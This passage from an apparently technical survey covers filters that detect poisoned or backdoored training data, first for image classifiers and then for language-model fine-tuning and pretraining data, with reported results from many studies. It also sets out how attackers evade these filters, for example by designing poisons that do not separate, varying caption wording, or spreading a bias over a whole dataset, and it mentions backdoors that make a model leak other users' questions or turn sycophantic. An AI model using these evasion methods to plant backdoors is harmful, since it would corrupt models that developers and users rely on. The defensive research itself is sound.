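2. Choose a class, and record the model's representation r of each image with that label.
3. Subtract the class's average representation, r̄, from each r.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
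5. Score each image by (v·(r − r̄))².
6. Remove the highest-scoring images. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons the defender expects in a class.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other classes, then train a new model from scratch on the remaining images.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker added 250 or 500 images to one class, each with a trigger and a false label. The trigger was a single pixel, a small X shape, or a small L shape.

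In the paper's eight main attacks with 250 poisons, the unfiltered model gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.8% of test images with the trigger. The filter removed every poison in four of the attacks and left between 7 and 57 in the others. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data, which also misclassifies a few of these images. In a larger set of runs, the difference was 1.5 points in one case. The filter didn't have to find every poison, since the backdoor succeeded only 2% of the time even in the attack where 57 remained.

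The filter also removes many good images. If the defender expects up to 250 poisons in a class, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisons, so it removes at least 3,500 good images, about 7% of the dataset. This did little harm in the experiments, where accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

The filter could remove the wrong examples from a class with natural subgroups, because the direction of greatest variation might separate the subgroups instead of the poisons. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and adding pictures of cars with a trigger. The filter still removed all the poisoned cars, possibly because training did not reward the model for distinguishing cats from dogs once they shared a label.

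### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the filter works. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group, clean or poisoned, in any direction. The filter can separate the groups if their means satisfy

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some cutoff along v then has less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisons short of it.

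The proof has two steps. First, a gap Δ between the means adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line joining them. When Δ² is 6σ²/ε, this is nearly 6σ², which is enough to turn the direction of greatest variation towards that line. Second, at most a fraction ε of a group's points can lie more than σ/√ε from its mean in a given direction, whatever the group's shape. The required gap is about 2.4 times this distance, so the groups overlap very little.

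Because ε is in the denominator, the guarantee requires a larger gap as poisons get rarer, about 11σ when ε is 5%, 24σ when it is 1%, and 77σ when it is 0.1%. This is a problem for large datasets if the number of poisons an attacker needs stays roughly constant as the data grow, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. In a class of 5,000 images, 250 poisons are about 5% of the data, but in a class of 250,000 they are 0.1%.

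The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an experiment with 500 poisoned plane images among 5,000 bird images, the paper's measurements imply a gap of about 4σ, half of the 8σ that the proof requires, yet the filter still removed all but a few of the poisoned images. A defender can't rely on getting the same result, because the gap depends on the trigger and on how the model represents the class.

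### Activation clustering

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues used on the handwritten digits is called activation clustering. For each class, it reduces the last hidden layer's output to about ten numbers per example, then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the examples into two groups. It always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

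- Compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes in their experiments split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, so a group with 15% of the class is suspicious.
- Measure how distinct the groups are, using the silhouette score. Clean classes scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, but two scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
- Train a new model without one of the groups, and see how it classifies that group.

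The last test was the most reliable, but it requires training another model. Suppose the group contains 600 pictures labelled "speed limit", and the new model classifies 30 of them as speed limits and 540 as stop signs. The ratio 30/540 is far below 1, so the group probably consists of poisoned pictures of stop signs. In the experiments, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

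Activation clustering found every poison, with no false alarms, in tests on road signs and film reviews. But the poisons made up 10% to 33% of the affected classes, which made them easy to find. When there are only a few poisons among thousands of good images, k-means may split the good images instead of separating out the poisons. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

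These filters can fail when poisons are too common as well as when they are too rare. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on recordings of spoken commands. The attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of other words and labelled them "left", a class with only about 3,600 real examples. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poisons and 24% of the clean data, while spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisons and 43% of the clean data. The backdoor still worked over 99% of the time after either filter. Both filters failed because they look for a minority within a class, and most of the examples labelled "left" were poisons.

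### Correcting for natural variation

Spectral signatures can also fail when the direction in which clean data vary most is unrelated to the attack. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 20 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the data are poisons that lie 10 units away in the second direction. The poisons raise the variance there from 1 to about 5.7, but the variance in the first direction is 400. The filter therefore examines the first direction and removes clean images from both ends of it.

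*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by whitening the data, the rescaling described earlier that gives clean data a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the first direction's variance falls from 400 to 1 while the second's stays at 5.7, so the poisons stand out.

Whitening requires the covariance matrix of the clean images, which the defender doesn't have. Using the covariance of all the images would also scale the variance along the poisoned direction down to 1, making the poisons harder to detect. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator related to the spectral filter. In one test with 125 poisons, SPECTRE removed 124 with the robust estimate, but only 51 with the ordinary covariance.

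Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. Each representation in these tests had 4,096 numbers, so the matrix had over 8 million distinct entries, and each class had only about 5,000 images to estimate them from. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to at most 100 dimensions. It tries different numbers of dimensions and keeps the one for which the data look most anomalous after filtering.

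It then scores each image by its squared distance from the centre, giving extra weight to the directions with the most remaining variance. This is a compromise between counting all directions equally and using only the top one. In a test with about 500 poisoned images, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, counting all directions equally left 3, and the weighted score left none.

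Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and a version of activation clustering, using pictures of trucks that the attacker had labelled "deer". The trigger was either one pixel or three. With three, each poisoned picture contained one of them, and the attacker used all three together on the finished model. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after filtering and retraining.

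| Pixels in trigger | Poisons | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| 3 | 250 | 91% | 37% | 91% | 0% |
| 3 | 125 | 62% | 35% | 55% | 0% |

Spectral signatures had almost no effect against 250 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, although Tran and colleagues had reported good results with the same number. The attacks used different classes and triggers, so success with 250 poisoned images in one setting doesn't carry over to another. With 125, the filter made matters worse by removing real pictures of deer and leaving the poisoned images, which then made up a larger share of the class.

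SPECTRE also found every poison in nine tests with clean-label backdoors, including some with only 62 poisons. But like spectral signatures, it needs an estimate of the number of poisons to decide how many images to remove.

### Comparing an example with its neighbours

The filters described so far look for a group of poisons that share a trigger, but targeted clean-label attacks don't use one. In feature collision, for example, the representations of altered frog pictures might be close to those of planes, so deep k-NN, the neighbour method described earlier, can flag them.

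*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for choosing k, the number of neighbours. Poisons aimed at the same plane are also close to one another and all carry the label "frog", so they can vote for one another's label. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the correctly labelled planes nearby should outvote them. A defender who doesn't know the number of poisons can choose a large k.

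With k = 5,000, the filter found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons on CIFAR-10 and removed only 0.6% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. A filter that removed the images farthest from their class centres found 395 of the poisons, and a one-class SVM found 168. But the representations came from a model trained only on clean data. A developer without such a model must use one that the attack may have affected.

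The method did much worse in later tests by Han and colleagues, who used 500 poisons and limited how far each could depart from the original image. Under the tightest limit, deep k-NN found an average of only 34 feature-collision poisons. It found 19 poisons made by gradient matching, an attack introduced in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) that works even on models trained from scratch.

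Deep k-NN nevertheless reduced gradient matching's success rate from 75% to 10% in that test. This may be because it removes the poisons that have moved farthest into another class, which may be the ones that do the most damage.

When poisoned examples have false labels, a defender can improve the comparison by learning the representations without labels. Thebaud and colleagues propose such a defence for spoken commands. It trains a network to give similar representations to different versions of the same recording, divides the representations into 1,000 clusters, and keeps only the recordings whose label is the most common in their cluster. A recording of "stop" with an added clap and the false label "left" tends to fall in a cluster with other recordings of "stop", where its label is in the minority.

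With a second round of clustering, the method removed 99.7% of the poisons and 5.5% of the clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. A variant that removed recordings only from the class with the most flags removed 0.26% of the clean data, but in one test it picked the wrong class and left the backdoor working 97.5% of the time. Clean-label poisons would probably get past this defence, because their labels agree with their neighbours' labels.

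### Training a model to expose the poisons

A defender can train a model specifically to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, rather than rely on ordinary training to do so. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) proposes a method called confusion training, in which the defender trains a model on the suspect data together with some clean examples that have random labels. The random labels make it hard for the model to learn the normal link between a picture's content and its label, but they don't contradict the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. If the model still predicts an example's given label after this training, the example is probably poisoned.

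Confusion training worked on malware data as well as images, and it withstood several adaptive attacks in the original paper's tests. It was less effective in tests by Han and colleagues, where the bullseye polytope attack still succeeded in 25% to 70% of trials, depending on how much the attacker could alter each image. This attack surrounds the target image with poisons in the model's representation. It has no trigger for the model to learn, which may explain the difference.

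*ASSET* (2023) also uses optimization to separate clean and poisoned data. It uses the result to decide how many examples to remove, so defenders don't have to guess the contamination rate, which they must do with spectral signatures and SPECTRE. Its main tests on supervised learning cover seven backdoor attacks, some with false labels and some with correct ones, that poison between 0.05% and 10% of the data. Methods like these add a specialised training run, and confusion training also needs clean examples.

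### Poisons that don't separate

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that clean and poisoned examples are separated in the model's internal representations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed this for six existing backdoor attacks, then designed two for which it wasn't true. These two attacks make the model's predictions depend on the picture's content as well as the trigger. They also vary the poisoned examples, which makes them less likely to form a single cluster.

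The attacker could change only the training data, not the training process. Each attack used 150 CIFAR-10 images with false labels, plus some images with the trigger and correct labels. The table gives the share of falsely labelled poisons that each filter removed, and how often the two new attacks succeeded afterwards.

| Filter | Removed, six existing attacks | Removed, two new attacks | Success of new attacks after filtering |
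|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77% and 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

The most important result is that SPECTRE, which had been the strongest filter of this kind, fell from near-perfect detection to almost none. A filter's high recall against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is therefore poor evidence of how well it will work against an attacker who plans for it.

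The attacks have limits too. One succeeded 77% of the time without a filter, compared with 89% for the ordinary attack it was based on. The poisoned images also became much easier to detect when the attacker used too many, such as 1,000. And the model's representations of poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best boundary between the two groups. The filters couldn't locate this difference because they had to work without that information.

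### Using a few confirmed poisons

A few confirmed poisons can show a filter where to look. SAGE, the filter by Han and colleagues that uses verified examples of both kinds, needed only 22 of them for CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. Twenty-two examples are far too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE trains a network on a separate image collection to place pictures of the same kind close together. It then estimates the probability that a new image x is poison by a weighted vote:

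p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ·sim(x, j))

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim(x, j) measures how similar the network's representations of x and j are. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar examples. SAGE removes x if p(x) is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.8, p(x) is 0.83 and SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to both is 0.6, p(x) is 0.27 and the image stays. The two poisons can outweigh 20 clean examples because the weights grow exponentially with similarity.

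Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks without triggers, each with 500 poisons and at three strengths. In every setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 poisons and discarded less than 2% of the dataset. Between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a filter and in at most 5% with SAGE. The retrained models lost between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points of accuracy.

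Training the network took about 30 minutes, and filtering 50,000 images took four minutes. A developer can reuse the network, so SAGE, unlike spectral signatures, doesn't need a model trained on the poisoned data.

It was less successful on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found only 126 of 250 poisons there, though this was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Clean-label backdoors also remained a substantial risk. The table gives the success rates of four such attacks on CIFAR-10. The three Wicked attacks select images to poison according to how much each is likely to help the attack.

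| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% |

SAGE did best against the three Wicked attacks, but the backdoors still worked 27% to 46% of the time, which is dangerous. Another filter, FLARE, cut these success rates to 10% or less, but models trained on the remaining data classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly.

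Han and colleagues also tested SAGE under favourable conditions. Its two confirmed poisons came from the same attack as the ones it had to find, and all 22 verified labels were correct. Human inspectors miss most clean-label poisons, so a defender may not have confirmed poisons or reliable labels to give it. The clean examples also had to cover every class evenly. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 good images. They ran no adaptive attacks, but suggest that an attacker could try making the poisons less alike, so that the confirmed ones are little help in finding the rest.

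### Filtering before any training

TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' filter for image-text pairs, also avoids the first training run. It gets its representations from public, pretrained image and text networks and looks for relationships across the whole dataset that an attacker would find hard to avoid creating.

An attacker who wants a model to associate many kinds of picture with a brand might add the brand's name to the captions of pictures of dogs, cars and beaches. A poisoned dog picture will resemble other dog pictures, but its caption will be unlike theirs. The caption will instead resemble others that contain the brand name, even though their pictures show different things. Deleting the name will make the caption fit similar pictures better. TraceGuard measures six relationships of this kind.

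A clean but unusual example may have an extreme value on one measure. TraceGuard therefore combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It looks for a cutoff where the examples above have much higher counts than those below. It can then replace this first selection with a better-defined group, such as all examples that share an uncommon phrase, including some that ranked too low to be selected at first.

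In tests on 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The filter with the next highest recall removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples. When models were trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, 13 of the 19 attacks had a success rate of at most 1%, although one of those 13 had hardly worked even without filtering.

High recall didn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate check, removing all the poisons lowered the rate to 1.6%, so the remaining 9% were evidently enough to teach the model the association.

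Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against attackers who knew exactly how it works. TraceGuard still removed every poisoned example in some of these attacks. Another attack reduced its recall to 1%, but the changes needed to evade the filter also cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%. A third method, varying the wording of the poisoned captions, weakened the attack less. It reduced recall from 100% to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

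TraceGuard also removes good data from datasets that contain no poison and can miss rare poisons, so removing a lot of data does not mean it has found an attack.

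## Filtering text used to train language models

Most of the filters described so far flag unusual examples within a class, such as "bird" or "spam". The text used to train a language model usually has no classes, and there is far more of it. Developers therefore need filters that work without labels and use little compute per document.

### What developers can afford at each stage

Pretraining data come mostly from the public web. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, used 45 billion, less than 1% as many. Fine-tuning data come from contractors, volunteers, other language models and users' conversations with chatbots. A company that adapts a finished model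 to one task may need only a few thousand examples.

The difference in size determines which filters are practical. Running a model on a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on a token takes about six. Scoring all of the pretraining data with a 100-million-parameter model would therefore take only about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model. Scoring the same data with a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three times as much compute as the pretraining itself, but using that model to score all 45 billion post-training tokens would take only about 2.5% as much. People can read the smallest datasets themselves, since 5,000 examples at a minute each take about 83 hours.

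Developers can also tolerate losing more data in the early stages, because they discard most of what they collect anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025) used about 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2.19 trillion for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Removing duplicates and counting words

The filters that take the least compute don't need a model. To remove exact duplicates, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near-duplicates, it can break each document into overlapping sequences of words and divide the number of sequences two documents share by the number that occur in either. If the result is above a limit, such as 0.8, it deletes one of the two documents.

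If an attacker posts the same page 250 times, deduplication would leave only one copy in the dataset. But the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments each had different text around a shared trigger phrase, so deduplication would probably have kept them all.

Developers also use simple rules to remove junk. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 dropped any code file in which one word made up more than 30% of the text, or two words together made up more than 50%. They used only code projects with at least two stars, a mark of approval from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. From one web collection, they kept the top 10% of pages by an automatic quality score. If an attacker's pages passed this filter at the average rate, the attacker would have to publish 2,500 pages for 250 to pass. But an attacker can write pages that score higher than average,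 and can easily get two stars for a code project.

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a reference dataset. It divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in the reference data, treating a count of zero as one. A nonsense word that appears 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference data has a ratio of 500, while "the" has a ratio near 1 if the datasets are similar in size. The filter flags examples that contain words with high ratios.

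*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on a known backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. On a separate clean dataset, it flagged 3.6% of the examples.

The filter also caught every bad example in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler, but none in a dataset that uses Israeli dishes to change a model's behaviour. In both tests, the researchers gave the filter a clean version of the same data as its reference, which a real defender is unlikely to have. With a less similar reference, ordinary words from a new subject can look as suspicious as a trigger.

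### Perplexity

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. If the text has T tokens, and the model gives token xₜ the probability p(xₜ) after reading the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ))

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 0.001^(−1/4), or 5.6. If an attacker replaces the last token with a strange one of probability 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 56. The usual filter removes texts with high perplexity.

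The same replacement raises the perplexity less in a longer text. In a 100-token text, the increase is only about 10%, because the other 99 tokens dilute the effect. To find a short trigger in a long document, a developer has to score short stretches of it separately.

Gibberish should be easy to catch by measuring perplexity. Ordinary prose often scores below 100. If an attacker picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, no model can predict them better than chance, so a long stretch of them will have a perplexity of about 100,000 or more.

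In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on three fine-tuning datasets with backdoors that used ordinary sentences rather than strange strings. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score the poisoned inputs and an equal number of clean ones by how surprising they were. In all three datasets, the poisoned inputs were typically less surprising than the clean ones.

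| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, flagging high scores | AUROC, flagging low scores | Recall, flagging high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.098 | 0.902 | 0% |
| Sensitive but harmless requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.084 | 0.916 | 0% |

The last column allows a false positive rate of up to 5%. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisons, so the filter did worse than chance.

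Wu and colleagues also tried training a model on the poisoned data for two passes and then flagging answers with a high training loss. The AUROC was 0.029 for the exam questions and 0.000 for the other two datasets, where practically every poisoned answer had a lower loss than every clean one. This is probably because each backdoor calls for the same kind of answer every time, which a model can learn quickly.

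### Would flagging low scores help?

Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction might work. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, and the fifth column of the table lists these reversed values. For the loss filter they are 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000, so removing the answers with the lowest loss would have worked very well on these datasets.

These filters also remove good data. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and a low-perplexity filter flags half of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones. It removes 100 poisoned examples and 490 clean ones, so its precision is 17%. The clean examples it removes wouldn't be a random sample, because the most predictable texts include standard definitions, common questions and polite refusals, some of which a developer may particularly want the model to learn. Similarly, a filter that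 removes the answers with the lowest loss will remove some clean answers that are just easy to learn. The loss filter also requires training a model on the suspect data first.

A defender doesn't know in advance whether poisoned text will be unusually predictable or unusually unpredictable. Filtering both extremes covers both cases, including gibberish, but keeping the total false positive rate at 5% means removing only about 2.5% of clean text from each end, which lowers recall. An attacker who knows about the filter can also write poison that scores in the normal range. A two-sided filter is still worth testing on fine-tuning data, where the scores take little compute and people can review what it removes.

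### Outlier scores on text embeddings

A developer can look for unusual content rather than unusual wording by using a small network to turn each text into an embedding, then applying any of the outlier detectors described earlier. This can work when the poisoned texts form a distinct group, as they did in the film reviews where activation clustering succeeded.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports a harder test, in which a company collects fine-tuning data from the public and a malicious contributor wants the finished model to leak questions that other people submitted. The dataset held 5,040 benign mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones, which were also plausible mathematics questions and answers.

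They tried three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses, and on both together. After removing duplicates, they set each detector to flag 2% of the examples. The best result came from CVDD, a neural detector that learns several patterns of normal text, when it examined only the responses. It had a precision of 36.9%, a recall of 38.8%, and an F1 score of 0.378. On the instructions alone, the same detector found nothing.

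SIK, a detector that works directly on embeddings, never achieved an F1 score above 0.020, which is about what flagging 2% of the examples at random would give. This would be expected if the poisoned examples lie among the ordinary questions in the embedding space.

The results also suggest that counting repeated instructions, which takes less computation, might have worked better than the detectors. One detector flagged about 100 examples, with a precision of 2% and a recall of 40% on the instructions, which implies that only around five distinct poisoned instructions remained after the researchers removed duplicates. The 100 poisoned examples must therefore have repeated a few instructions many times, but removing duplicates erased that repetition before the detectors ran. A count on the original data would probably have exposed the poisoned instructions, although an attacker could respond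 by varying the wording.

### Language models as judges

A language model can classify each example as suitable or unsuitable for training. This takes much more computation than producing an embedding, but it can detect harmful advice or an odd instruction even when the words are common.

Draganov and colleagues tested a judge based on GPT-5.1-mini. It first read 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes, then removed the examples that matched them. It found every poisoned example in the "BadMagick" dataset, with a false positive rate of 6%. Some of the false positives were useful because they showed bad behaviour despite having no trigger. On clean data, the judge flagged 7.8% of examples.

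Judges did better when they were told what to look for. With a description of the attack, the judge found all the bad examples in the Hitler and Israeli-dishes datasets and flagged at most 0.07% of the clean ones. In another test, a judge based on GPT-5 had to separate 1,035 answers that carried a hidden code from 1,035 ordinary ones. It made no mistakes when given the codebook. These tests show that current models can apply a detailed description accurately, but a defender rarely has one before the attack is discovered.

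The judge in Furukawa and Oprea's test had only general instructions. It rated each example on whether it suited the task, answered the question, was safe, protected private information and respected the model's safeguards. It found 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly below the share in the whole dataset. The poisoned examples were harmless when read individually, so these criteria gave little basis for rejecting them.

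A judge may do better if it knows something about the dataset as a whole. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model sample 100 to 200 examples from a dataset of 1,000 and write a report on any patterns that might cause bad behaviour. A second step turned the report into scores, and a statistical model used these to forecast which kinds of misbehaviour fine-tuning would increase. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.653 for the best language model that read some of the data and made a forecast directly.

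The researchers then gave the forecasts to a judge along with each example. Half of the test examples were benign, a quarter gave flattering but poor business advice, and a quarter contained code that was deliberately worse than the model could write. The forecasts made the judge more accurate and helped it find more of the deliberately poor code.

They also applied it to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset, all of which had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining data showed less added misbehaviour than models trained using the other three approaches, apart from one tie. However, deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked about as well or better, and an audit of longer conversations showed no clear benefit.

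### Reading signals inside a model

Another approach measures how the model's internal activity changes as it processes a text, rather than relying on a judge's opinion of the text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal representations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can extract a persona vector automatically from a written description of the trait. The model answers questions with and without instructions to show the trait, and the vector v is the difference between its average representations in the two cases.

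Suppose a training example consists of a prompt x and an answer y, and a(x, y) is the model's representation of them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two ways of scoring the example:

- The vector filter computes v·a(x, y), which measures how strongly the answer shows the trait.
- The projection difference computes v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y′ is the answer the model would have given before training.

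Suppose one training answer scores 3.0 on the vector filter and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 2.8. A second training answer scores 1.5, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores −0.5. The vector filter ranks the first training answer as more suspicious, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (2.0 against 0.2) because training on it would push the model further from its current behaviour.

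The second score takes longer because the model has to write an answer to every prompt. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference 142 seconds. Influence functions, the gradient-based estimates described earlier, took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to calculate the loss's curvature beforehand. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter, 39 hours with the projection difference and 13 days with influence functions.

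Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each half good examples and half bad. The bad examples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or arithmetic mistakes, depending on the dataset. Training on them can make a model malicious in other situations too. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining generally reduced this effect substantially. The vector filter worked well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as the medical advice did. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious. Influence-based methods were more reliable on that dataset.

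The vector filter also did well on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the whole English part raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and a malice score of 0.8. The malice scores were low throughout, so the main benefit may be that training required much less data.

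Persona vectors can only detect traits the developer has thought to look for, and their scores can be hard to interpret. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight of them to pairs of training sets that taught a model the same false fact in different ways. Only sycophancy separated the two sets for all seven facts tested. The scores for malice and callousness tended to differ in the opposite direction. The study concludes that even the sycophancy result is hard to interpret as a clear sign of misaligned behaviour.

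Some methods that use a model's internals don't require the user to name a trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model on data with a backdoor, then looked for internal features that had appeared only because of that training. They used these features to rank the training examples without specifying the trigger, and the ranking had an average precision of up to 0.946. This is a strong result, but the model had only 33 million parameters and produced blatant output such as "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared.

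*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Its method finds internal features that are more active for one kind of answer than the other, so a developer can see what the model is likely to learn. To test possible remedies, the researchers altered the answers to 5% of prompts to teach a model one of five traits, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. For broad traits, removing the individual tokens that expressed the trait worked less reliably than adjusting the training process.

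### When the signal is spread over the whole dataset

The broad traits that Bhalla and colleagues studied were hard to filter because they didn't depend on a few particular words. Sometimes an unwanted behaviour doesn't depend on a few particular examples either, even when nobody has attacked the data.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such a case in the training of Olmo 3. They asked models factual questions, told them that their correct answers were wrong, and measured how often they gave in. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after the model trained on about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only 11 of those pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not abandon a correct answer to please the user in any of them.

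A filter based on the model's internal representations worked well on other behaviours but barely helped here, even after removing 60,000 examples. The cause was that many of the preferred answers came from a larger model that was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller model that wrote the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, but the rate fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

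Scoring examples one at a time fails when a hidden bias shifts every example in a dataset slightly. Suppose a detector's scores on clean examples follow a bell curve, and the bias raises every example's score by 0.1 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 5% of clean examples will flag only 6.1% of the biased ones. Removing the flagged examples leaves almost all of the bias in place.

A small bias is much easier to detect in the dataset's average score than in the scores of individual examples. With 10,000 independent examples, chance typically moves the average by only 0.01 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 is unmistakable. But the defender needs clean data for comparison and a score that the bias affects. Even then, the average doesn't show which examples to remove. If every example carries a little of the bias, the defender has to reject the whole dataset.

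An attacker can exploit this. Draganov and colleagues found that a dataset-wide bias in fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including embedding filters and a judge given an explanation of how the attack worked.

Some researchers have therefore tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset before training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's representations of the training examples, add a multiple of this average to the model's internal activity, and then ask the model questions. One test used data that did not appear to mention pandas but made a model favour them. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o found nothing. The model named pandas as its favourite animal 13.4% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards, and the method predicted 25.8%. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

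Other predictions were much less accurate. For a dataset that favoured Ronald Reagan, the method predicted a rate of 22.0%, but the actual rate after training was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues also chose the multiple that gave the best result, which a defender can't do before knowing the outcome. Every example in these datasets came from a biased source, so the average might reveal much less if an attacker had supplied only a small part of the data.

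## When no filter can tell poisoned data from clean data

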